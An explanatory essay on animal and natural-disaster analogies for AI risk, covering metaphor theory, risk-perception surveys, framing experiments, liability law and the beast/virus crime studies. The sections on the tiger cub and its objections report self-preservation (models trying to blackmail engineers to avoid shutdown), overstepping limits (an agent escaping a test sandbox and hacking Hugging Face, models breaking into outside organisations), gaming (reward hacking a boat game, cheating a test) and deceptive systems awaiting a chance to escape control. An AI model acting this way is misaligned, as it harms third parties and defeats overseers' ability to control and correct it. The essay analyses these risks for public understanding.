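# Wild animals and tsunamis as analogies for the risks of technology, and what experiments show about their effects

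## How a comparison with a natural danger works, and how its effect is measured

People who warn about a new technology often compare it to something dangerous in nature, such as a wild animal, a flood or a storm. Such a comparison is a hazard analogy. People have used many of them to describe artificial intelligence (AI). Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, reports that animals and natural forces recur across studies of how the media describe AI. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared humanity to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub" in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that a "tsunami is coming at us", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

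Comparing AI to a tiger cub and comparing it to a tsunami are both alarming, but they give listeners reasons to do different things. The owner of a tiger cub can give it up, build a cage, or try to find out what sort of adult it will become, and all of this is easier while the animal is small. A listener who takes this comparison seriously has a reason to control AI or not to build it. Someone who sees a tsunami from the beach cannot stop it or slow it down, and the sensible response is to warn the neighbours and run uphill. Taken seriously, this comparison is a reason to prepare for AI on the assumption that it will arrive anyway.

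Few researchers have tested whether listeners react in these ways when AI is compared to a natural danger, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with texts about crime, storms, disease, migration and economic crises.

### Source, target, mapping and implication

Every hazard analogy has a source, the familiar thing the speaker draws on (a tiger), and a target, the thing the speaker wants to explain (AI). The idea that such pairings shape thought as well as speech comes mostly from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who set out their theory of conceptual metaphor in 1980. One of their examples is argument (the target) as war (the source). English speakers say that somebody attacked a position or defended a claim, and on Lakoff and Johnson's account, people partly understand arguing as a kind of fighting. The mapping is the list of matched features, with speakers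 as armies, claims as positions and concessions as retreats. An implication is a belief about the target that follows from accepting the mapping, for example that every argument must have a loser. The source also affects what people overlook. The vocabulary of battle makes it hard to notice that two people who argue may be working on the same problem together.

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed rules for which features of a source carry over. She separated attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In her main example, which compares an atom to the solar system, a listener first pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The listener then discards attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and keeps relations, concluding that the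 electrons revolve around the nucleus.

People also leave out some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner argued that they do this because mass belongs to a connected system, in which mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another, and heat does not. She called this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

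These rules exclude the tiger cub's stripes from the comparison and keep a short causal story. A keeper raises a young animal, the animal grows stronger than the keeper, and the keeper's safety then depends on the animal's temper. In the tsunami's causal story, a distant event sets the water moving and the people on the shore have no influence on it. AI developers fit the keeper's role in the first story, but their place in the second is much less clear.

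People then extend the match by projecting onto the target anything in the source that connects to the shared system and that the target does not yet have. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these projections candidate inferences. They are the implications of the comparison, and they may be wrong. Gentner lists three checks: an inference should be consistent with the rest of the match, it should not contradict what is already known about the target, and it should be relevant to the purpose at hand. The vividness of the source is not one of them. For example, comparing an AI model to a tiger cub implies that danger comes with age. A cub grows up without further help, but an AI model gains most of its abilities because a developer trains it further or builds a successor, so the inference needs some adjustment before it fits.

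The speaker also has to supply the source, because people seldom think of a structurally similar case by themselves unless it resembles the new one on the surface. In a study that Gentner describes, participants had to make a persuasive case about a scenario that was analogous to the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also looked like it, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. A computer program looks nothing like a tiger or a wave, so most listeners would probably not think of either comparison unprompted.

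### Dread and unfamiliarity

Part of the appeal of natural dangers lies in what makes people afraid of a hazard in the first place. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of how people judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated it and described the method in detail. Participants scored each item on nine seven-point scales:

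- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed to the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

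Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so Fischhoff and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings. They found two. The first is dread, which covers risks that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, which they called unknown risk but which can conveniently be called unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects.

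*Rating the Risks*, a report from the same line of research, found that lay people placed nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, although an official reactor safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Across the whole list, experts' judgments of risk closely followed the annual number of deaths. Lay people's judgments followed it only moderately, but ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted those judgments almost perfectly.

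The pattern has lasted fairly well. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans, who ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as people had in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order). Two factors again explained the ratings, but dread was now the more influential. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) sometimes found three factors in American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always went together, as did the two measures of missing knowledge, but for half of these topics lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

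A new technology often scores high on unfamiliarity and gives people nothing in particular to picture, whereas a large predator is familiar and easy to picture. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains dread with the example of being eaten alive by a shark, which people can understand without ever having met one. Ease of picturing seems to matter in its own right. Between 1978 and 2013, the ratings of mountain climbing and skiing moved about one and a half points towards the catastrophic end of the scale, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that vivid news coverage of recent avalanches was part of the reason. This explanation is a conjecture, and the two surveys had different participants, but it fits communicators' hope that comparing a technology to a natural danger will make people dread the technology too.

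If unfamiliarity frightens people, then explaining a strange technology through a well-known animal could work against this hope by making the technology less strange and so less frightening. The surveys cannot show which effect is larger, because they compare different hazards rather than different descriptions of the same hazard.

### Alarm and caution

A speaker who compares AI to a tiger usually wants people both to worry and to act, but these are separate outcomes. Alarm means that people judge a danger to be more severe or more likely, or feel more afraid. Caution means that they support steps to reduce the danger, or intend to take them.

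In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, how risky people thought an activity was did not reliably predict how much safer they wanted it to be. Participants stated how many times safer each activity would have to become before they found it acceptable. In 1978 the average answers correlated strongly with perceived risk, at 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, at 77, yet on average people wanted them hardly any safer. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but the participants who had rated risks wanted them almost eight times safer. The 1978 and 2013 samples differed in ways that make the change over time hard to interpret, and an acceptable level of risk is only a rough measure of support for a policy.

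Experiments on wording measure alarm and caution with a fairly standard set of questions. Liu and Chen (2023) used most of them, on scales from 1 to 11, in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, a study of warnings about loan fraud in China.

- For judged danger, participants rated how severe loan fraud was and how likely they were to encounter it. Studies of natural hazards often ask for damage estimates instead, such as the number of homes a hurricane will destroy.
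- For feeling, they rated their fear, disgust, anger and anxiety, and the researchers averaged the four.
- For policy support, they rated how high a priority the government should give to curbing the crime.
- For intended action, they rated their willingness to do four things in the coming year, including downloading an anti-fraud app and attending a public lecture.

Questions about how dangerous people think a technology is and how they feel about it measure alarm, while questions about which policies they support and what they intend to do measure caution. None of these questions measures behaviour, since someone who gives a 10 for planning to attend the lecture may still stay at home.

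### A framing experiment, step by step

Metaphorical framing means describing the same facts with one metaphor rather than another, or with a metaphor rather than literally. To test its effect, researchers vary only that wording. The second of Liu and Chen's two experiments is about as simple as such a test can be.

The researchers made three versions of a 70-word message about loan fraud, changing only one word. The message said that the "enemy", the "virus" or the "issue" of loan fraud had appeared around us. The literal version, "issue", was the control. Without it, the researchers could not have told whether a difference between "enemy" and "virus" arose because the first word raised concern or because the second lowered it.

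The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one version. People differ in age, politics, temperament and experience of fraud, and random assignment spreads those differences roughly evenly across the groups. After reading, everyone answered the same questions. Liu and Chen received 604 completed questionnaires and kept 482, after removing people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check, among others.

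*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. After the event, the median estimate of that probability rose from 50% to 70%, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose to 96%. It was sensible to measure these separately, since the first reflects alarm and the second is closer to caution. But the audience was exposed to the speaker's arguments, examples and reputation together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them changed people's minds, let alone isolate the effect of a single phrase.

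Liu and Chen found that the choice of word made no reliable difference to any outcome across all participants. Among people who had no experience of telephone or online fraud, either personally or through family and close friends, the "enemy" version produced higher ratings of severity than the literal one (9.10 against 8.41). The wording did not affect fear, other emotions, policy support or intended action. Their first experiment, which used a text about three times as long and full of war or disease vocabulary, found no significant effects of wording.

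The only positive finding is therefore that alarm rose while caution did not, in part of the sample and on one measure out of five. This could be due to chance, since researchers who check several outcomes in several subgroups will sometimes find a difference by luck. The lack of an effect on caution is also inconclusive. Average support for making fraud a government priority was already above 9 out of 11, so no wording could have raised it much.

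### Effect size and the number of people needed

A gap of 0.69 points on an 11-point scale is hard to compare with a gap in estimated hurricane deaths. Researchers therefore convert differences into an effect size, usually written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. In the fraud experiment it was about 1.8 for the two groups in question, so d is 0.69 / 1.8, or about 0.38. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that the average reader of the metaphor is more alarmed than about 64% of the people who read the control text. The two groups overlap so much that nobody could reliably guess from one person's answer which version that person had read.

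Small effects need large samples, because the averages of two groups differ a little by chance even when the wording does nothing. With n people in each group, the typical size of that chance difference is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n). Researchers normally want two things from a test. It should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect, which requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 times the chance difference. And it should detect a real effect 80% of the time, which requires the true difference to lie a further 0.84 times the chance difference above that threshold. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and solving for n gives an approximate formula:

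n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The numerator is 15.68. For d = 0.35 the denominator is 0.1225, which gives 128 people per group, or 256 for an experiment with one metaphor and one control. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample required. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 392 people per group, and detecting one of 0.5 takes 63. An experiment with 50 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.35 more than half the time, so a null result from a study of that size is weak evidence that the metaphor has no effect.

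Showing that a metaphor works on some people and not on others requires the largest samples. Suppose half the people in a sample have experienced a danger and half have not, and the effect size of the wording differs by 0.35 between the two halves. Detecting that difference takes about 512 people per version of the text, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.35. Liu and Chen had about 160 per version. Their test of whether experience changed the wording's effect on judged severity narrowly missed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05 (p = 0.071).

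## Wild animals in warnings about AI and other technologies

### Hinton's tiger cub, feature by feature

Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub in a CBS television interview broadcast in April 2025. He said this was the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", and that the cub's owner should worry unless they can be "very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" when it grows up. Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton also put the chance that AI will take control from humans at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". CBS News reports that he wanted AI companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research, and Nolan quotes him asking the public to press governments to act.

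The comparison implies that AI is harmless now, that it is growing, that nobody can tell from its present behaviour how it will behave later, and that its owner could still give it up. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

A tiger cub can scratch its owner but is very unlikely to kill them. In April 2025 that was a fairly good description of what AI systems could do to people without being told to. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton repeated the comparison that July and argued that language models were already behaving worryingly, for example by trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. DT Next's *Loss of control* recounts how, in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment, spent days on the internet before anyone noticed, and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to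 cheat on the test it was taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. These incidents make the comparison less accurate but the warning stronger, because AI systems are already dangerous in ways that a cub is not.

The claim that AI is growing is well supported. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes a decade in which new abilities kept appearing as developers used more computing power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put spending on infrastructure for training AI at tens of billions of dollars that year, with hundreds of billions to follow. Unlike a tiger cub, though, AI grows because people pay for it, so they can also decide how fast it grows. This difference may be shrinking, since Clark reported that AI systems had begun to write significant pieces of the code used to train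 their successors. The comparison is also misleading because tigers stop growing at a known size, while nobody knows whether AI's growth has a limit.

The implication about unpredictable behaviour is harder to judge, because tigers are in one sense predictable. Keepers know that adult tigers kill people, including people who raised them by hand. Hinton made the weaker claim that the owner should not assume the animal will be safe. A listener who pictures a full-grown tiger loose in the living room will probably think the odds are much worse than 10% to 20%.

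Clark gives an example of the unpredictability that AI researchers have in mind. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's own score as the reward. Instead of finishing the race, the agent found a barrel that gave a high score and drove over it again and again, hitting walls and setting its boat on fire each time. The developers had not foreseen this behavior.

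A more capable system might also behave well only while this suits its goals. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. No cub does this, so the comparison understates this risk. But a developer can test the same AI system in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, which no keeper can do with a cub.

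A cub has one owner, who can still give it up and would lose a pet. Several companies are building advanced AI, and each has reasons to continue if the others do. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because all the companies might prefer that everybody stopped, but one that held back its next system until it had solved the problem of control would go out of business. Humanity as a whole could therefore give up the cub, but no single company can easily do so. According to DT Next, Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, draws the same conclusion and wants a global agreement to slow development.

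### A creature, a gorilla, a feral animal and an angry beast

Clark made his own comparison at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He called the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said that people can hope to tame it and live with it only if they first admit that it exists.

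In Gentner's terms, inferences come from connected relations in the source, and a "creature" of no identified species supplies very few. A listener cannot work out how long it will take to grow or what sort of cage would hold it. The analogy does convey strangeness. Unlike a tiger, which is frightening but familiar, Clark's creature is frightening because nobody understands it. His proposals fit this emphasis on the unknown. He wants the public to force AI companies to publish what they know, including economic data, data on mental health and child safety, and details of systems whose goals differ from their developers' intentions.

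Clark does not suggest getting rid of the creature, and his company's business depends on keeping it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to this sort of talk from people who build AI because it lets them set the terms of the debate and makes them look like geniuses whose work others cannot understand. This is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, but it does not show that they are false.

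Russell's "gorilla problem", set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), puts humans in the place of gorillas and AI in the place of humans. According to Campanella's (2024) summary, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago. Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, although the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans do, and most people have nothing against gorillas but want timber and farmland.

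In the gorilla comparison, the danger comes from a gap in intelligence and doesn't require claws or hostility. The decision also has to come earlier. The owner of a cub can watch it for a while before deciding what to do, but the gorillas' ancestors would have had to act before the first humans existed.

The comparison fits badly here because the gorillas could not have acted. They did not design humans, whereas people do design AI. Russell's remedy depends on that difference. He proposes machines that are uncertain about their true objective, and argues that this would make them more controllable and deferential. The idea is that a machine that is uncertain about exactly what people want has a reason to ask them. It also has a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood.

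A feral animal, such as a goat living wild after its ancestors escaped from a farm, descends from animals that really were tame, unlike a tiger that only looked tame. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez (2026), in *Is AI becoming feral?*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that a technology people had under control can slip away from them, become worse than something wild, and become more dangerous still when they try to control it. Jerome Ravetz and Rafael Ramírez had already used the idea in a 2011 paper on "feral futures". According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Getting Your Head Around Post-Normal Science*, they argued there that conventional thinking about risk can worsen complex and uncertain problems, such as environmental disasters.

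Trying to control a danger can increase it. An antibiotic, for example, kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the general point that when things reproduce, those best at evading destruction go on to have descendants. If AI agents could copy themselves freely, a program that deleted every agent it detected would leave behind those it could not detect. Boudry thinks AI is still some way from that situation, because people control which systems get copied.

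The tiger cub and feral animal comparisons suggest somewhat different policies. The first implies that a technology should be tightly contained early, while the second raises the question of whether containment will make matters worse. The comparison does not answer that question, which depends on whether the technology can reproduce and adapt.

Scientists used animals in warnings well before the current debate about AI. In the 1990s the geochemist Wallace Broecker described the climate as an angry beast that people were poking with sticks. He was thinking of ice cores from Greenland, which showed that temperatures there had sometimes jumped by several degrees within decades. Broecker thought sudden changes in Atlantic Ocean circulation had caused these jumps, and he feared that greenhouse gases could trigger another such change.

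Broecker's beast implies that a small push can produce a large and sudden reaction, so it is sensible to stop pushing. The beast has no owner, and nobody could tame it or give it away. The metaphor is also easy to put into literal terms, since hardly anyone will conclude that the climate is really angry. "Creature" is a riskier word for AI, because some listeners will take it literally and Clark partly encourages them to.

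### Who answers for the animal

For centuries, the common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries) has held anyone who keeps a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it does, which means that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) quotes an 1857 Missouri case in which the court, following an older English authority, held that an owner keeps such an animal "at his peril" and pays for the damage if it escapes, however diligently he has tried to contain it.

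Pets and farm animals come under a milder rule. Scherer (2016) illustrates the difference in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* with a farmer whose pet wolf, Fang, escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer has to pay even if Fang has always been tame. If Fang were a chihuahua, the neighbour would generally have to show that the farmer knew this particular dog was dangerous. Scherer suggests dividing AI systems in the same way, treating autonomous weapons like wolves and systems with a proven safety record like chihuahuas.

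The definition of a dangerous species in Britain's Animals Act 1971 fits Hinton's comparison well. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its *fully grown* animals are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of a tiger cub is therefore liable on the same terms as the keeper of an adult tiger, however gentle the cub is. A similar rule for AI would base a company's liability on what its type of system can become, and the system's good behaviour so far would not be a defence.

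*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Act to AI agents, so that a user who releases one "into the wild" would be in the position of a keeper whose animal has escaped. It also notes that if agents misbehave only rarely and at random, a user might escape liability because they may have had no way of knowing that a particular agent was dangerous. Under the existing Act, that excuse can help the owner of a dog but not the owner of a tiger. Much would therefore depend on which AI systems lawmakers treated like tigers, and they would have to decide before seeing a fully developed system.

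Weil, a law professor, makes the fullest case for strict liability, beginning with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off somebody's hand. His main argument is that negligence, the ordinary rule under which a victim has to prove a lack of reasonable care, is too weak. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, an AI company that had run all the standard safety tests would probably not be liable for harm done by its system, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would make the company pay anyway, giving it a reason to consider whether to release the system at all. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues for strict liability, partly because the creators of AI admit that they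 do not know what their technology can do.

This works only if the company can pay. A tiger may kill a few people, but an AI system that killed a million would bankrupt its developer many times over. Once the damages exceed what the developer can pay, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get. Weil proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) for near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes. How much harm this can deter depends on how common near misses are. Suppose that a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion in one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could collect up to $10 trillion (1,000 × $10 billion) for each catastrophe that the industry risks. If there are only 10, the limit is $100 billion, and companies would have little financial reason to prevent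 anything worse. Weil accepts that governments might then need to approve systems before release, as they do with medicines.

It is also not obvious who the keeper is. Weil says it is the developer, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says it is the user. There may even be no keeper. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned robots and other machines run by AI to the Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades, which probably descend from released pets. They cite a study reporting that raccoon and opossum numbers there have fallen by 99%. Nobody knows who released the first snakes, so there is no one to sue. Stone and Stone therefore want rules that apply before anything escapes. They would license the people who make, "breed" or own risky AI systems, tag each system so that it can be traced, require kill switches, and consider making it a crime to release a system.

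Other lawyers prefer comparisons without animals. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, favours the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 treats AI more like a manufactured product. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would let people sue developers under strict liability as well as for negligence, and would treat businesses that substantially modify a system as developers too. A product is a better comparison than a tiger on this point, because a developer is responsible for the system's design as well as its containment.

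### Objections to the animal comparisons

#### AI has no evolved instincts

Tigers kill because their ancestors lived by hunting. AI systems have no such ancestors, so it is not clear why they would want to attack anybody or stay alive.

One common reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same means. Almost any task is easier if the system doing it keeps running and has more resources. Boudry quotes Russell's summary, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," but thinks the argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the argument some support, though, since the agent had no predatory instinct and was trying to cheat on a test.

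The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues instead that AI will acquire such instincts because it will evolve too. He expects natural selection to favour AI systems with drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered that this depends on who does the selecting. People bred docile dogs from wolves by choosing which animals had puppies, and developers can likewise choose obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI systems could become a grave danger if they began to reproduce without human supervision.

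In a recent paper that Boudry discusses, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. The objection is therefore a good one against the tiger analogy, because a tiger's instincts are inborn, but it is weaker against the feral animal analogy.

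#### People design AI and can change it

A developer can retrain a model that behaves badly, restrict what it can do or delete it, whereas nobody can rewrite a tiger's brain. This is probably the most important difference the animal comparisons leave out, and it is a reason to be more optimistic about controlling AI than about controlling a tiger.

Clark replies that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers set up the conditions for training, which produces a system too complex for them to have designed directly. They may also be able to change a system without knowing which change will work. Weil notes that existing methods of making AI follow human intentions are imperfect and may not work on more powerful systems. Soares regards this as an engineering problem that people can solve, but he doubts that competing companies will allow themselves enough time.

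Other people can also change an AI, a risk that a tiger's keeper does not normally face. One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes the usual picture of AI as a wild animal in a cage with thick bars, and says that the bars are melting. As computing gets cheaper, small teams become able to remove safety filters that large companies spent millions of dollars building.

#### The comparison assumes that AI has a will

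Hinton spoke of a cub that might *want* to kill its owner. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* counters that a language model has no mind and so cannot decide to do anything, including wipe out humanity. On this view, the real dangers come from people, who may use AI to build weapons or to put others out of work.

Powell makes a subtler version of the argument in *The Linguistic Foundations of "Agents on the Loose"*. He accepts that AI agents have deceived people, leaked private data and erased traces of their actions, and he calls these competent strategies. But he thinks this behavior follows from the way such systems recombine language, and does not show that an agent has intentions of its own.

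Clark says that neither his fears nor his policy ideas depend on whether AI is self-aware or only acting like a person, because in both cases something complicated is happening inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. Powell partly agrees, since he too thinks that people cannot simply order such agents to behave. The law on wild animals follows the same logic, in that a court can order a tiger's keeper to pay damages without considering whether the tiger meant any harm.

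The objection is still a fair criticism of the wording. "Want to kill you" suggests hatred or hunger, and a listener who expects hatred may overlook a system that does damage while carrying out its task. The wording may also affect how people respond. Researchers have tested this kind of effect with texts that call crime a beast and with human-like descriptions of AI.

### From tiger cub to mother

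In August 2025 Hinton suggested a very different model for living with AI, proposing that developers give it something like maternal instincts (Fortune, 2025). He argued that people will not be able to keep control by being stronger, because AI will be much more intelligent and will find ways around their restrictions. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, who responds because she cares about the baby.

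In this comparison, people are in the baby's position. A cub's owner is stronger than the cub at first and can use that time to build a cage or give the animal away. A baby has no such control over its mother, so its safety depends entirely on what she is like. Someone persuaded by the cub comparison has a reason to support limits on AI development, while someone persuaded by the mother comparison has a reason to support research into making AI care about people. The second person may also see less reason to slow development, although the comparison doesn't rule that out.

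Hinton's new comparison also brings back the problem of instincts. Human mothers care for their children partly because evolution shaped them to, and AI has no such history. Developers would have to create the instinct themselves and make sure it survived further training. That is the hardest job, but the comparison leaves out the people who would do it, because babies do not design their mothers. It also has no equivalent of the keeper. Scherer considered a parent and child as a legal model for AI, but he made the AI system the child, so that its owner would be responsible for what it did. If AI is the mother, nobody in the comparison would clearly have to pay for its mistakes.

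Even if the plan worked, people might not be in charge. A good mother often overrules her baby because she cares about it. Russell, by contrast, wants machines that defer to people, including when people decide to switch them off.

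## Crime as a beast: the best-known experiments and the dispute over them

The best-known test of whether an animal metaphor changes how people want to deal with a danger used crime as the danger. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented American city. The report called crime either a beast or a virus, and the psychologists asked readers what the city should do.

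### The Addison experiments

To find out what each metaphor might imply, the researchers asked 28 other people to imagine a real wild beast preying on a city or a real virus infecting one. People wanted to track down the beast and then kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find out where it came from, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. If readers apply these remedies to crime, calling it a beast should make them favour police and prisons, while calling it a virus should make them favour tackling causes such as poverty and bad schools.

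In the first experiment, 485 students read a six-sentence report, mostly crime statistics, about the city of Addison. The report had two versions, which differed only in the metaphor they used for crime. One described crime as "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other described it as "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the proposals into enforcement and social reform. Of the students who read the beast version, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version.

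The researchers also asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 3% underlined the metaphor, and most chose the statistics, which were the same in both versions. People's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether a comparison swayed them.

The second experiment changed a single word, describing crime as either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. Among 253 American adults, 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group proposed enforcement. Many of them had asked for more police, which is hard to classify because officers can prevent crime as well as punish it. The researchers had also asked what a police officer's role in Addison should be. When they used those answers to sort the unclear proposals, the shares proposing enforcement fell to 59% and 37%.

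The word "beast" seems to matter only when it describes crime. To test whether it makes people think of hunting and cages regardless of what it describes, the researchers had a third group write down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Almost equal shares of the two halves of this group, 64% and 65%, proposed enforcement.

The metaphor's position may matter too. In the fourth experiment, people chose which of four issues they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. In the fifth, the same sentence came last and the difference disappeared (31% of the beast group and 36% of the virus group). Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people understand what follows. For example,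 the crime report that participants read says the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could suggest either broken fences or a poor immune system.

These experiments tested only whether people choose the kind of remedy that fits the metaphor. None of them measured alarm. They also didn't measure how much caution people wanted, since hiring police and improving schools are both ways of reducing crime. The experiments are still relevant to AI, because people who compare it to a tiger cub usually have a remedy in mind.

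In the first experiments, people wrote their own answers, so they may have put down whatever came to mind first and might have dropped it if they had seen the alternatives. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) instead had readers choose from a list of four or five policies. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who had read about crime as a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who had read about it as a virus, which was a smaller effect than in the first experiments.

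In two of these experiments, the researchers asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison", and about half could not. Those who had forgotten the metaphor chose a policy that matched it 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who remembered it. A metaphor may therefore influence people who could not recall it a few minutes later.

### The challenge from Amsterdam

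Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) raised three objections to this work in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. The experiments had no control version that described crime literally. The researchers had not asked people's opinions before they read the report, so nobody knew whether anyone had changed their mind. And the text contained other metaphors that fit both a beast and a virus, such as a city that was "in good shape" and then "succumbed", so the effect might not have come from one word.

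Steen and colleagues therefore added a version in which crime was a "problem", and wrote a second set of texts without the supporting metaphors. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. Participants ranked five policies after reading, and in the first two experiments also before reading. Each person's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices.

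The metaphor made no reliable difference in any of the four experiments. In the fourth and largest, the average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference either. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that the first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect. But they had calculated that 967 people would be enough, and the fourth experiment had more than that.

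Reading the report seemed to affect people's answers, whichever version they saw. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. This suggests that a few facts about rising crime influenced people more than the choice of metaphor did. However, the scores before and after reading are not fully comparable, because the first question was about crime in the country's ten largest cities and the second was about the city in the report.

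### One ambiguous answer

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues' data did show the effect. Their argument depends on how one of the five policies is classified, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach." In 2011, 35 raters gave it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so both teams counted it as enforcement. When 242 people rated it in 2014, the average was 37. The ratings of the other four policies had hardly changed.

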